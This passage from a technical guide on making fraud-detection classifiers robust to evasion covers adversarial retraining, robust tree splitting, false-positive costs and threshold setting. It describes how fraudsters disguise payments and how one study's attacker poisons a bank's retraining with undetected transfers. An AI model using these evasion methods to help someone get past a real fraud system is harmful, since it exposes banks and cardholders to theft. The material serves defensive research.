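The parameters *θ* are everything that training can adjust, which in a tree model means the splits and the numbers at the ends of the branches. Each training transaction has features *x* and a label *y*, which is 1 for fraud and 0 for legitimate. The set *A*(*x*) contains the versions of the transaction to consider. For a fraud, these are all feasible *x′* whose cost *c*(*x*, *x′*) is at most the attack budget *ε*. For a legitimate transaction, the set contains only *x* itself. The model's score for *x′* is *s*θ(*x′*), and *L* is the loss.

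The inner maximum is the search for evasive transactions, and the outer minimum is the training. A search rarely covers every allowed version of a transaction, so the "worst" version is the worst one the search found. The model also has to keep catching undisguised fraud, so teams usually train on a mixture of altered and original examples. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, give altered examples a weight *α* and the originals 1 − *α*, so setting *α* to 0 gives ordinary training.

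### A loop for boosted trees

A neural network can meet new adversarial examples throughout its training, but Dyrmishi and colleagues put the computing cost at 8 to 10 times that of normal training. Boosted trees allow a simpler arrangement because the model grows by adding trees. Melo and colleagues used this loop:

1. Train the classifier on unaltered transactions.
2. Pick a share of the training frauds and search for the best disguise for each one.
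3. Replace those frauds with their disguised versions, still labeled as fraud.
4. Add trees until performance on the validation data stops improving.
5. Attack every fraud in the validation data, measure clean and robust performance, and return to step 2 unless the results have leveled off.

In step 4, a disguised fraud with a score of 0.17 counts as a large error, so the new trees raise the scores of payments like it.

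In step 5, the team searches again because retraining makes the first examples outdated. New trees might raise the scores of evening purchases between €90 and €100, which would catch the €95 headphones but not an €80 purchase at noon. The new trees also correct errors on honest payments, which can lower the scores of other disguised fraud, so the model may miss cases it used to catch.

### Results on card payments

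Melo and colleagues tested the loop on data from a payment processing network. They took every card with a fraudulent transaction but only 5% of the cards without one, then kept only the online payments. This left about 34 million transactions, 1.2% of them fraudulent. The sampling inflates that rate, and the true rate could have been as low as 0.06%. Their starting model, built with LightGBM, had the 58% recall and 0.42 partial AUC given earlier.

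Updating the aggregated features was the hard part, because recomputing them from the full records after each change would slow every round of training. The researchers estimated them in two ways. For busy groups, such as a large online shop's payments over the past month, they looked up the average value at the new hour, because one payment barely changes it. For small groups, such as the payments on one card, they used regression models trained on payments shifted in time by between a minute and a week. They discarded the aggregated features that these models predicted poorly, after checking that the fraud classifier did about as well without them.

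Estimating the aggregates makes training practical but weakens the test, because in the runs that included changes of time, some successful disguises may have relied on combinations of counts and totals that no real series of payments would produce. A team using the method can estimate the aggregates during training and compute them exactly for the final test.

Before retraining, the researchers compared search methods. Random search with 500 tries found a way past the model for 20% to 80% of frauds, depending on the attack budget. The success rate rose sharply once the budget allowed a new card. Greedy search did better than random search at nearly every budget, so the researchers used it in the retraining loop.

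They also varied the share of training frauds that they disguised. A larger share made the model robust sooner, but its final robustness was about the same and its performance on unaltered data fell more. They settled on 5%, which had lowered partial AUC on unaltered validation data by only about 1%.

On the later test data, retraining reduced performance more, by 4% to 7%, and the drop was largest for models trained against the strongest attacks. A drop of that size would take a partial AUC of 0.42 to about 0.40 or 0.39. Without retraining, moderate attacks cut the model's performance by about 30%, which would leave a partial AUC of about 0.29, and the most aggressive attacks reduced it to guessing. Retraining prevented these losses. The 30% refers to partial AUC, so preventing that drop doesn't mean the institution would lose 30% less money.

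Whether retraining catches more fraud overall depends on how many frauds are disguised. If the retrained model did equally well on disguised and undisguised frauds, it would catch more than the original once roughly 13% to 23% of frauds carried a moderate disguise. It probably does somewhat worse on disguised ones, which would raise the break-even share. An institution that has found only a handful of evasions could therefore catch less fraud after retraining than before.

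The researchers generated all the attacks in the test with their own search. As a more demanding trial for future work, they suggest training a model on data from before a known change in fraudsters' behavior, then testing it on what the fraudsters did next.

### FraudBench's comparison of defenses

In 2026, Zeng and colleagues compared several defenses. They retrained their neural network on examples from the gradient attack described earlier, and separately tried clipping, which pulls any numerical value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit before the model scores the record. They also attacked the ensemble. The attack included repairs and frozen features on three of the datasets, but not on the anonymized card transactions, which have no rules to enforce. The table gives PR-AUC averaged over three runs, and every column after the first shows performance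 under attack.

| Dataset | Undefended, no attack | Undefended | Retrained | Clipped | Ensemble |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lending Club loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS payments | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov payments | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| Card transactions | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

The loan result is the most convincing. The attack had cut PR-AUC by two-thirds, and retraining recovered the entire loss, with almost no variation between runs. On the IEEE-CIS payments, where frozen features had already weakened the attack, the gain of 0.041 is only slightly larger than the variation between runs, as is the gain on Sparkov. Retraining didn't help on the card transactions, but each test set had only about ten frauds, so this is very weak evidence.

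On the loans and the IEEE-CIS payments, the retrained network scored higher under attack than the undefended network did without an attack. An attack normally lowers a model's score, so retraining probably did no harm to clean performance on those two datasets and may have improved it. That differs from the 4% to 7% loss in the Feedzai experiment, possibly because the network was a weaker model to begin with. On the IEEE-CIS payments, XGBoost reached 0.548 in the test that filtered out nearly all of the attack, well above the retrained network's 0.453.

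Clipping was unreliable because the attack could move each value by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so it seldom pushed anything past the limit of three. Clipping mostly altered real extremes, such as very large amounts, which can be useful evidence of fraud. The ensemble did best on the card transactions, but it was no better than the undefended network on the loans and much worse on the other two datasets.

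The retrained network faced the same attack in the test as in training, with the same limit on changes. The gains are therefore close to a best case, and a fraudster who uses another method may do better against the network. The experiment didn't include retrained trees, so the Feedzai results are more useful for a team with a boosted-tree model.

### Which examples to train on

An attack that can't fool the model produces useless training examples. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked an XGBoost model that detects phishing addresses. Averaged over a range of attack sizes, the model's accuracy was 98% under ZOO and 36% under Square Attack. ZOO needs a gradient, which a tree model's stepped scores don't provide, so it moves in random directions. Retraining on its output would add noise, which can do harm. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency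 of Training Robust Decision Trees*, tested random forests on 1,000 German loan applications. Under attack, a forest trained on noisy data was 50% accurate, compared with 70% for an ordinary forest.

The examples also need to resemble what real attackers do, and obeying the rules of the data doesn't guarantee that. Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained a random-forest malware detector in four ways, each time using the same 1,500 malicious files disguised by a different attack. They then tested the detector on malware that still worked after a realistic attack had altered it.

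| Source of the retraining examples | Examples that obeyed the data's rules | Altered malware detected |
|---|---:|---:|
| No retraining | – | 76.3% |
| Gradient attack | 0% | 76.8% |
| Evolutionary search without rules | 2% | 75.4% |
| Evolutionary search with rules | 100% | 75.8% |
| Realistic attack on the files themselves | 100% | 95.2% |

The evolutionary search with rules produced records that satisfied all the constraints the researchers had written down, but retraining on them did not help. The frequencies of certain bytes were the easiest features for that search to change. The realistic attack also changed which system functions a program imports, and it moved the files much further from their original positions. Using four times as many examples from the less demanding attacks made no difference either.

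The unrealistic examples that protected the botnet detector were much closer to realistic ones. Both the unrealistic and the realistic attack changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from one network port, and they pushed records in almost the same direction. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples are useful only if they resemble realistic ones in which features they change, in what direction and by how much.

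The malware result suggests a similar risk for payments. If a search for adversarial examples succeeds mostly by delaying purchases until an earlier payment drops out of a 24-hour window, a model retrained on those examples could still miss a thief who switches cards. Before a long training run, a team can compare its generated examples with about 50 confirmed evasions to check whether both change the same features by similar amounts.

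Confirmed evasions are the most realistic examples available, and they belong in the training data. But they are few, they arrive weeks late, and they show only what fraudsters have already tried. Generated examples are plentiful and can cover methods that nobody has used yet, but they depend on the testers' assumptions. It is sensible to use some of the confirmed evasions to set the limits of the search and hold back others, preferably the most recent, for the final test. If retraining on generated examples doesn't help the model catch real evasions it has never seen, those examples are probably unrealistic.

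### How many examples, and how strong

The share of altered examples varies widely between studies. The Feedzai researchers disguised 5% of their training frauds. Rajhans and Khawarev used a 20% share of adversarial examples to train neural networks on phishing addresses and network traffic. This raised accuracy, averaged over attack sizes, by about 8 to 12 percentage points and lowered accuracy on unaltered data by 2% to 4%. Neither share is a rule, so it makes sense to start low and raise the share only while robust performance on the validation data is still improving.

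Adding disguised frauds to the training data without removing the originals raises the share of fraud. In the example detector's data, 0.2% of transactions are fraud, and adding one disguised copy of each fraud would raise that to almost 0.4%. The model would then learn to give higher scores in general, which adds false positives. Melo and colleagues avoided this by replacing the originals. A team that wants to keep both can give each half the weight. The weight also needs to be split when a search finds 30 disguises for one fraud, because at full weight that case would count as much as 30 others.

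The attack budget assumed in training determines how much protection the model gets. In experiments by Kireev and colleagues on the IEEE-CIS payments data, attackers had little success until they spent more than the defender had assumed. When the defender assumed $10 and the attacker had $1,000, the attacker could make a large profit. But setting the budget too high reduces accuracy. A model trained for a $30 budget lost so much accuracy that removing the features an attacker could change would have worked better.

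Prices probably explain that result. At the costs the researchers assumed, an attacker could change all three features they were able to alter (card type, email domain and device) for $20.30. A model that has to withstand an attacker with $30 to spend can therefore hardly use those features. The ordinary model was 75.5% accurate, and a model with the three features blanked out was 68.5% accurate. Any fraud team can compare its hardened model with one that leaves out the features an attacker can change. If the hardened model performs worse on clean data, the simpler model is better, because no change to those features can fool it.

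Kireev and colleagues also trained with their profit-based budget, which varies with each transaction's value and so concentrates training on the frauds worth disguising. Attackers who sought profit consistently made less money against these models than against models trained with a single budget, for the same loss of accuracy. Neither method was clearly better against attackers with a fixed budget. The researchers therefore recommend the profit-based budget when the attacker's aim is unknown. They tested their method only on neural networks because it needs gradients, but a search for adversarial examples against boosted trees could use the same budget limits.

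The Feedzai results also support matching the training budget to the likely attacker. The model trained with a budget of 30 points, which is too small to allow a new card, withstood small attacks better than models trained with larger budgets. Raising the budget from 65 points to 82 made almost no difference, partly because 65 points already allowed every type of change.

### Building robustness into the trees

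Another approach needs no adversarial examples because it changes how the trees are split. An ordinary tree uses the split that best separates fraud from legitimate transactions, while a robust tree uses the split that would separate them best after attackers had moved their transactions across it wherever they could.

Suppose most frauds in one branch of the tree are for amounts between €210 and €260, and most honest purchases there are for less than €200. A split at €200 separates the two groups well, but if a fraudster can cut the price by €100, every one of those frauds can cross to the honest side, making the split worthless in the worst case. A split on the shop's number of recent frauds may separate the groups less neatly, but a fraudster can't change that number for a given shop. The robust tree would use this second split.

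Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, turned this idea into a training method for XGBoost and random forests. At each branch, it looks for the feature and threshold that maximize

*H*(*I*) − max *H*(*I*L, *I*R).

*I* is the set of training transactions that reach the branch, and *H* measures how mixed the classes are. *I*L and *I*R are the groups to the left and right of the split. The maximum is taken over every way attackers could distribute the transactions within reach of the threshold between the two sides. With *n* such transactions there are 2ⁿ possibilities, too many to check, so the algorithm places them one at a time on whichever side makes the split worse.

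The range of changes an attacker can make may differ by feature and by direction. Engineers label each change as having negligible, low, medium or high cost, and give lower-cost changes wider ranges. In the researchers' illustration with six records, the ordinary split classifies all six correctly before attackers alter their records, but only four afterwards. The robust split classifies five correctly both before and after.

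Robust splitting also avoids the long computing time that the strongest attacks would add to retraining. An exact method for finding the smallest change that fools a tree model can take up to an hour per example. At that rate, disguising the example detector's 1,600 flagged frauds would take more than two months on one machine. Faster attacks exist, but Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which retraining against attacks that alter few features left a model weaker against attacks that make small changes to many features.

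The method was tested on 25 features of links posted on Twitter, some of which led to spam. The last column shows how much an attacker had to spend to evade each model, relative to the ordinary model.

| Model | Accuracy | FPR | Cost of evasion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary XGBoost | 99.4% | 0.9% | 1 |
| Cost-aware, narrow ranges | 98.2% | 2.1% | 9.9 |
| Cost-aware, wider ranges | 96.5% | 4.1% | 10.6 |
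| Same range for every feature, 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 8.0 |
| Same range for every feature, 0.10 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 15.6 |

The model with narrow ranges achieved nearly the 10.6-fold increase that the researchers emphasize, with half the false positives. Knowing which features are easy to change clearly helped, since the cost-aware models beat the one with a uniform range of 0.03 on both false positives and cost of evasion. Some of the difference between the robust models and ordinary XGBoost could come from size alone, because the ordinary model had 30 trees and the robust ones had 150 much deeper trees.

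In 2025, Gerlach and colleagues compared several robust learners using up to 10,000 payment records from the IEEE-CIS dataset. They allowed only tiny changes, up to about 0.00015 per feature, and used an exact method to check whether any such change could alter a decision.

| Learner | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary random forest | 77% | 10% | 0.3 |
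| Ordinary boosted trees | 76% | 3% | 2.2 |
| GROOT random forest | 77% | 76% | 2.5 |
| Robust random forest | 76% | 73% | 2.2 |
| Robust boosted trees | 74% | 41% | 3.1 |
| Robust Boost, using one-split trees | 78% | 78% | 2,823 |

There are reasons to doubt the apparent success of GROOT, a fast way of choosing worst-case splits that added two seconds to training. The researchers had set the limit so that attacks would fool an ordinary forest on about 10% of the records it classified correctly, but in this experiment the figure was 87%. They also warn that a model can appear robust by predicting the majority class almost every time. A classifier that labels every payment legitimate gives the same output under attack, but it catches no fraud. Robust Boost's identical scores with and without an attack would fit that explanation, and accuracy alone can't rule it out. A fraud team repeating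 the test should measure recall at a fixed false positive rate.

That comparison did not test the cost-aware method, and its newest learner dates from 2021. For boosted trees, the kind of model most fraud teams use, the fast version was also the weakest of the four robust learners.

Robust splitting has a more basic limitation for payments, which is that it considers one feature at a time. It can't represent how a later purchase time changes a card's daily count, its daily total and the shop's recent activity together. It also assumes the attacker can use the full range on every feature at once, which overstates what an attacker with a fixed budget can do. Retraining on transactions with recomputed aggregates avoids both problems, so it is the better main defense for a classifier that depends heavily on a card's history.

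A simpler restriction on the trees, available in XGBoost and LightGBM, can still help. It prevents the score from falling as a chosen feature rises. If that feature is the number of payments on a card in the past day, a thief who adds small purchases can't lower the score through that count. The restriction does little harm when fraud risk already rises with the count, but a team should check this first, because some customers with many daily payments are among the safest.

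## What retraining does to false positives

Retraining on disguised frauds raises the scores of payments that resemble them, and honest customers make most of those payments. If the model learns to flag a €95 headphone purchase at six in the evening, it may also flag everyone who buys headphones after work. The number of new false positives depends largely on whether the model can tell the disguised frauds from the honest purchases.

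### How added frauds raise honest customers' scores

Suppose 1,010 past payments take the same path through every tree in a model, so they all get the same score. Of these, 1,000 are legitimate and 10 are fraudulent, so a well-calibrated score would be about 1%. With a decision threshold of 5%, the system flags none of them.

The testers then generate 100 disguised frauds that fall into the same group, and the team adds them to the training data. The group now contains 110 frauds among 1,110 payments, so the model learns a score of 9.9%. When another 1,010 payments like the originals arrive, the system flags them all, including the 1,000 from honest customers. For the example detector, one such group a month would raise the FPR from 0.5% to 0.6% and recall from 80% to 80.5%.

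The model still can't distinguish frauds in this group from honest payments, so the system catches all 100 disguised frauds only by flagging everyone in the group. A test on disguised frauds alone would miss these false positives and make the retraining look very successful. Giving the added frauds less weight doesn't help. At a weight of 0.4 each, the score is 4.8% and the system flags nobody. Raising the weight to 0.45 brings the score to 5.2%, and the system flags everybody.

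The team can correct a score *s* for the added examples. If they multiplied the number of frauds by *m*, the corrected score is

*s* / (*s* + *m*(1 − *s*)).

In this group, *m* is 11, and the correction lowers 9.9% back to 1%. The 1,000 customers get through again, but so do all the frauds, real and disguised.

A team usually knows *m* only for its whole training set. If it added one disguised copy of every fraud, *m* is 2 overall, and the correction lowers this group's score only to 5.2%, so the system still flags everyone in it. The same correction lowers the score of a group that received no added frauds from a correct 9% to 4.7%, so the system stops flagging that group. Replacing the original frauds with disguised ones, as Melo and colleagues did, keeps the total number of frauds constant, but the disguised frauds are still concentrated in groups full of honest payments.

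The higher score, about 10%, would be right if fraudsters began sending 100 such payments for every 1,000 honest ones. The number of generated frauds therefore acts as a forecast of how often criminals will use a disguise, even though a search program will produce as many as the team asks for.

### When the model finds a real difference

Retraining works much better if the frauds differ from honest payments in a feature the model hadn't been using. Suppose 9 of the 10 real frauds in the group use a delivery address that is new to the card, compared with 50 of the 1,000 honest payments. Ten frauds may be too few for the model to learn this pattern from. If 90 of the 100 generated frauds also use a new address, the model has enough examples and splits the group by whether the address is new.

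| Delivery address | Honest | Real frauds | Generated frauds | Learned score | Corrected score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New to the card | 50 | 9 | 90 | 66% | 15% |
| Used before | 950 | 1 | 10 | 1.1% | 0.1% |

After the correction, the system still catches 9 of the 10 real frauds, and it flags 50 honest customers instead of 1,000. This works only if the difference the system learned also exists in real fraud. If the search software gave its frauds new addresses but only one of the ten real frauds had a new address, the system would flag the same 50 honest customers and catch only one fraud.

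Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, found a false difference of this kind in loan data. They trained a neural network to predict defaults, then retrained it on applications altered by FGSM, a gradient attack that moves each changeable feature by a fixed amount. Under that attack, the retrained network had an AUC of 0.952, higher than the ordinary network's 0.901 on unaltered loans. An attack shouldn't make defaults easier to recognize, but the researchers explain that the network learned to detect the fixed shift itself. Against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters a decision, the same network's AUC was only 0.891.

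The study also shows that retraining can move false positives in either direction. These are the neural network's results on unaltered loans:

| Attack used in training | AUC | Defaults caught | Good loans flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.901 | 77.3% | 17.5% |
| FGSM | 0.897 | 68.4% | 11.2% |
| DeepFool | 0.900 | 78.7% | 19.0% |
| Mixture of attacks | 0.899 | 71.9% | 13.8% |

The AUC hardly changed, so the retrained networks ranked loans about as well as before. Most of the change in false positives came from an overall shift in scores, up or down, and resetting the threshold would largely undo it. A fifth of these loans ended in default, so the percentages themselves don't apply to card fraud.

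### Frauds that become training examples of honest behavior

Routine retraining can also lower the scores of fraudulent transactions, because frauds that nobody disputes enter the training data labeled as legitimate. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack on online bank transfers that exploits this weakness. It used an Italian bank's data from the same two periods as the surrogate attack by Carminati and colleagues, and the two studies share three researchers.

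The simulated attacker uses malware to watch 30 customers' accounts and learns how much each customer usually transfers, and when. The attacker prepares similar transfers and scores them with a surrogate model trained on the older data. If the surrogate rejects a transfer, the attacker lowers the amount and tries again. When the attacker had limited knowledge of the bank's system, the surrogate rejected about nine in ten transfers. The attacker submits the ones it accepts, and the bank protects an account as soon as it flags a transfer from that account.

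Every week or two, the bank retrains its model with the undetected transfers labeled as legitimate. The attacker then makes larger and more frequent transfers, and the greediest version of the attack can raise the amount by 175% in one round. In the tests with limited knowledge, the mislabeled transfers made up only about 0.01% to 0.02% of the data. But they also become part of the victims' histories, so the recipient is no longer new when a second transfer goes to the same account.

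Over two months, attackers with limited knowledge stole between €42,000 and €388,000 from undefended systems, depending on the detector and the strategy. The bank eventually protected 53% to 91% of the victims. An attacker who knew the whole system was never detected and stole as much as €1.03 million.

These sums depend on no victim complaining for two months, which is unlikely when thousands of euros are missing. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the wrong labels, because the attacker raises the amounts anyway and the researchers didn't run a version in which the bank kept the undetected frauds out of training. Retraining weekly instead of every two weeks generally made little difference, except that a neural network facing an attacker with full knowledge lost almost twice as much.

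A bank can reduce the danger by waiting for disputes to come in before it trains on recent payments. The 60-day gap that Manapat described at Stripe would have kept every fraud in this simulation out of the training data until the attack was over. However, the model would learn about new kinds of fraud two months late, and the undetected transfers would still enter the victims' histories immediately.

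### Artificial frauds made from honest payments

The defense proposed by Paladini and colleagues is a form of adversarial retraining that starts from honest transfers instead of known frauds:

1. Train the model as usual, including any artificial frauds from earlier rounds.
2. Pick recent legitimate transfers at random. Keep the amount and time, which a thief can copy, and change details such as the recipient's account and the network connection.
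3. Recompute the aggregated features, score the altered transfers and keep those that the model accepts as legitimate.
4. Put these into the training data in place of the originals, labeled as fraud, and train again.

In the researchers' example, the method changes a €3,100 transfer to an Italian account so that it goes to a Spanish account over a different network, without a text-message confirmation. The amount and the time, to the second, stay the same. The altered record could equally describe an honest customer paying a Spanish hotel while traveling, which is probably why the method adds false positives. Replacing the original payments with the altered ones strengthens the effect. If 100 of the honest payments in the group of 1,010 became artificial frauds and stayed in the group, it would contain 900 honest payments and 110 frauds, and the score would rise to 10.9%.

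The researchers varied the proportion of artificial frauds among the training frauds from 0 to 50%. As it rose, errors on disguised frauds kept falling for logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM). For the other detectors, these errors fell until the proportion reached about 30% and then rose again. False positives generally increased with the proportion, most steeply for the neural network. Recall on ordinary frauds stayed roughly stable except for the SVM and the active-learning system. Above about 30%, adding artificial frauds therefore generally increased false positives without making most of the detectors better at catching disguised frauds.

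For the final test, the researchers chose the share that worked best for each detector without more than doubling its false positives. The table shows the average amount stolen, in thousands of euros, across three attack strategies before and after the defense.

| Detector | Original FPR | Artificial share | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| XGBoost | 5.0% | 10% | 187 → 1 | 158 → 0 | 424 → 102 |
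| Random forest | 7.3% | 30% | 55 → 4 | 81 → 14 | 294 → 89 |
| SVM | 4.4% | 50% | 291 → 25 | 251 → 36 | 920 → 247 |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | 40% | 256 → 63 | 316 → 87 | 673 → 295 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | 20% | 267 → 114 | 276 → 97 | 502 → 326 |
| Active learning | 9.4% | 20% | 53 → 49 | 57 → 25 | 274 → 207 |

XGBoost did best and needed the fewest artificial frauds. According to the paper's introduction, where the defense didn't stop attackers with limited knowledge outright, it reduced the average theft by 32% to 96%. The 32% figure seems to be a mistake, because 31.89% appears in the detailed results as an increase for the active learning detector. In individual tests of the other five detectors, the reduction ranged from 45% to 100%.

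The active-learning system was already one of the hardest to defraud. In the black-box tests, the defense reduced its average loss by only 6%, and under the most cautious attack strategy its loss rose from about €47,000 to €61,000. With weekly retraining, some losses rose by up to 39%. Some of these changes may be due to chance. Defenses that search the training data for anomalies brought no consistent benefit, yet with them the random forest's average loss changed by anywhere from −32% to +46% in the limited-knowledge tests. The researchers attribute such swings to the choice of victims.

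The defense mainly caught thieves on their first attempts. A thief who got past that stage could still steal more each week. In one test of the SVM, the weekly growth in theft rose from 83% to 256%, although the total stolen fell by 68%. The researchers suspect that the wrong labels had already corrupted the model by the time a thief got past the first attempts.

The choice of examples mattered. Retraining the neural network on examples from a gradient attack designed for images changed its average losses by only −6% to +13%.

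Across the six detectors, the defense increased false positives by 13% to 83%. The study excluded increases above 100%, so the top of this range partly reflects that limit. It also didn't test the original detectors at the higher false-positive rates, where they would have caught some of the same thefts, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from recognizing fraud better. The frauds used to train the detectors were almost all synthetic, and the surrogate learned from the same bank's customers.

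### What an 83% rise means

An 83% rise multiplies the false positive rate by 1.83. For the example detector, that would take the rate from 0.5% to 0.91%, a rise of 0.41 percentage points, and false positives from 4,990 a month to about 9,120. If recall stayed at 80%, precision would fall from 24% to 15%, and the system would stop nearly six honest customers for each fraud it caught, instead of three.

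The same relative rise adds many more false positives when a detector starts with a higher false positive rate. The rate for the neural network in the bank-transfer study would rise from 4.6% to 8.4%, which is 38,000 more false positives per million honest transfers.

A relative rise measured at one threshold may not hold at another. The smallest increase consistent with the published figures is 13% of 4.4%, or about 0.6 percentage points. Adding 0.6 points to the example detector's FPR would more than double it, to 1.1%. A team should therefore measure the increase at its own threshold and report it as both a percentage and a number of customers.

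### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Dyrmishi and colleagues say a key limitation of adversarial training is the difficulty of balancing robustness against ordinary accuracy. Melo and colleagues, for example, measured a 4% to 7% loss on unaltered payments. Researchers disagree about whether better methods could avoid that loss.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some data nothing can. They imagined records with one strong feature, which indicates the right class 95% of the time and which small changes can't reverse, and a great many weak features, each only slightly better than chance. A classifier that averages the weak features is more than 99% accurate. But an attacker who moves each of them a little can make them all point to the wrong class. If the strong feature is right with probability *p*, a classifier with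 an error rate of at most *δ* on unaltered data has a robust accuracy of at most

*δp* / (1 − *p*).

When *p* is 95%, a classifier that is 99% accurate without an attack can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. More data wouldn't remove this limit, because it follows from how the features are distributed. In payments, the amount, hour and internet address resemble the weak features. They help catch thieves who don't disguise their transactions, so a model that leaves them out to resist disguises will catch fewer of those thieves.

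Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided the problem into two parts:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of records that a model classifies correctly but that an attacker could move across the decision boundary. "Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" gives an example in which records lie along a line cut into narrow strips that alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the strips makes no errors without an attack, but an attacker can push every record into the next strip, so its robust error (the error rate under attack) is 100%. A classifier that labels everything positive has a robust error of 50%, the lowest possible in this example, but it is also wrong half the time without an attack. A payment company using such a classifier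 would flag every payment. The paper's training method, TRADES, has a setting that controls how much ordinary accuracy to give up for a smaller boundary error.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real data may not look like these examples. They proved that some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust if every pair of records from different classes is at least twice as far apart as an attack can move a record. They also measured the distances in four sets of images. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the closest pair from different classes was 0.21 apart, while typical attacks move a pixel by 0.03. They blame the accuracy that robust models lose in practice on training methods that generalize poorly. Hongyang Zhang, who led the 2019 paper, also co-wrote this reply.

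However, a robust classifier can exist and still be hard to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes problems where an ordinary, accurate classifier is easy to learn and a perfectly robust one exists, but argues that the robust one takes more data to learn. This matters to fraud teams even where fraudulent and legitimate cases are well separated, because they have very few examples of fraud.

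Studies of rare classes have found similar results. In *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025), simple models learned to separate two artificial classes, one up to five times rarer than the other. As the imbalance grew, accuracy on the rare class fell, and adversarial training led to more errors under attack than ordinary training did. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, also found that the method can widen performance gaps between classes. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) attributes uneven robustness to a skewed training objective and proposes altering each class's examples by a different amount.

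Those results suggest that retraining lowers recall on fraud rather than raising false positives. Which error increases probably depends on which records the training alters. Standard adversarial training alters every class, which can lead the model to assign more of the rare class to the common one. Fraud teams usually alter only frauds, because nobody disguises an honest payment as a fraud, and this tends to make the model flag more honest payments instead.

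Fraud data probably resemble the overlapping examples more than the photographs. A thief who spends €95 on headphones at six in the evening may produce nearly the same record as an honest cardholder, and the thief can change a payment far more than an image attack changes a pixel. But some features that a thief can't change may separate fraud from honest payments, as they largely did in the IEEE-CIS payments that Zeng and colleagues tested. So the trade-off is likely to be severe for some kinds of payment and slight for others.

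A team can estimate how much the fraudulent and honest payments in its own data overlap. For each confirmed fraud, it looks for honest payments that closely match the features the thief couldn't change. It then recomputes the aggregated features and works out how hard it would be for the thief to copy the rest. If a thief can feasibly copy an honest payment almost exactly, retraining can't catch the disguised fraud without also flagging customers who pay that way. The classifier would need new information to separate them, such as data about the device that placed the order.

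## Moving the decision threshold

Moving the decision threshold is quicker than retraining. It needs no new examples, and the team can reverse it the same day. But moving it to catch more fraud also flags legitimate payments with scores in the same range, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much missed fraud and false alarms each cost.

### The cost rule

Suppose a missed fraud costs an institution *L*, a false positive costs *c*, and a payment has a probability *p* of being fraudulent. Approving the payment has an expected cost of *pL*, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*. Flagging is cheaper when

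*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

This is a simple case of a rule that Elkan (2001) derived in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* for any two-way decision. If *L* is $200 and *c* is $5, the threshold is 5/205, or 2.4%. It then makes sense to stop a payment that is 97% likely to be honest, because one missed fraud costs as much as 40 false positives. Both costs are invented, as are all the figures for the example detector below.

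The full rule also counts the value of correct decisions. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, because it may prevent more fraud or lead to an arrest, and refusing a legitimate payment costs $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With those values, the bank should refuse a $20 payment if its probability of fraud is above 34%. The threshold falls to 8.7% for a $240 payment and 3.8% for a $1,000 payment.

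Elkan warns that all costs must be measured from the same baseline. A fraud team breaks this rule if it counts the profit on each approved honest payment as a gain and also counts the loss of that profit as a cost of each false positive. This double counting overstates the cost of false positives and pushes the threshold too high.

### Why the scores have to be probabilities

The cost rule requires calibrated scores. A model is calibrated if its scores match actual fraud rates, so that about 2.4% of the payments it scores at 2.4% are fraudulent. Raw scores are often not calibrated. Suppose the team trained the example detector with every fraud counted ten times, a common way to stop a model from ignoring a rare class. The correction for added frauds converts its raw threshold of 0.20 to 0.20 / (0.20 + 10 × 0.80), or 2.4%, so the threshold already suits the costs above. A team that mistook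 raw scores for probabilities might lower it to 0.024, which corresponds to a fraud probability of about 0.25%.

Elkan proved that this kind of correction works when the share of fraud changes but frauds and honest payments each look the same as before. It would still work if ordinary fraud doubled, but it fails under evasion, because evasion changes what frauds look like.

In a normal month, the payments that score just below the example detector's threshold consist of 4,990 honest payments and 80 frauds, so 1.6% are fraudulent and approving them is the right decision. Fraudsters then start altering payments until they pass, and the number of frauds in this group rises to 200. Now 3.9% are fraudulent and flagging the whole group would save money, but the model's scores still imply a fraud rate of 1.6%.

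Once the disputes have arrived, the team can recalibrate by comparing recent scores with confirmed outcomes and fitting a new conversion from score to probability. This corrects the average probability for the group, but it doesn't help the model distinguish the 200 frauds from the 4,990 honest payments.

### The example detector under attack

Suppose fraudsters now rework 800 of the 2,000 monthly frauds, and the detector catches only 20% of those. It still catches 80% of the other 1,200, so it catches 1,120 in total, and recall falls from 80% to 56%. The team considers two lower thresholds.

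| Raw threshold | FPR | Ordinary frauds caught | Reworked frauds caught | Total recall | False positives |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.20 | 0.5% | 80% | 20% | 56% | 4,990 |
| 0.12 | 1% | 84% | 39% | 66% | 9,980 |
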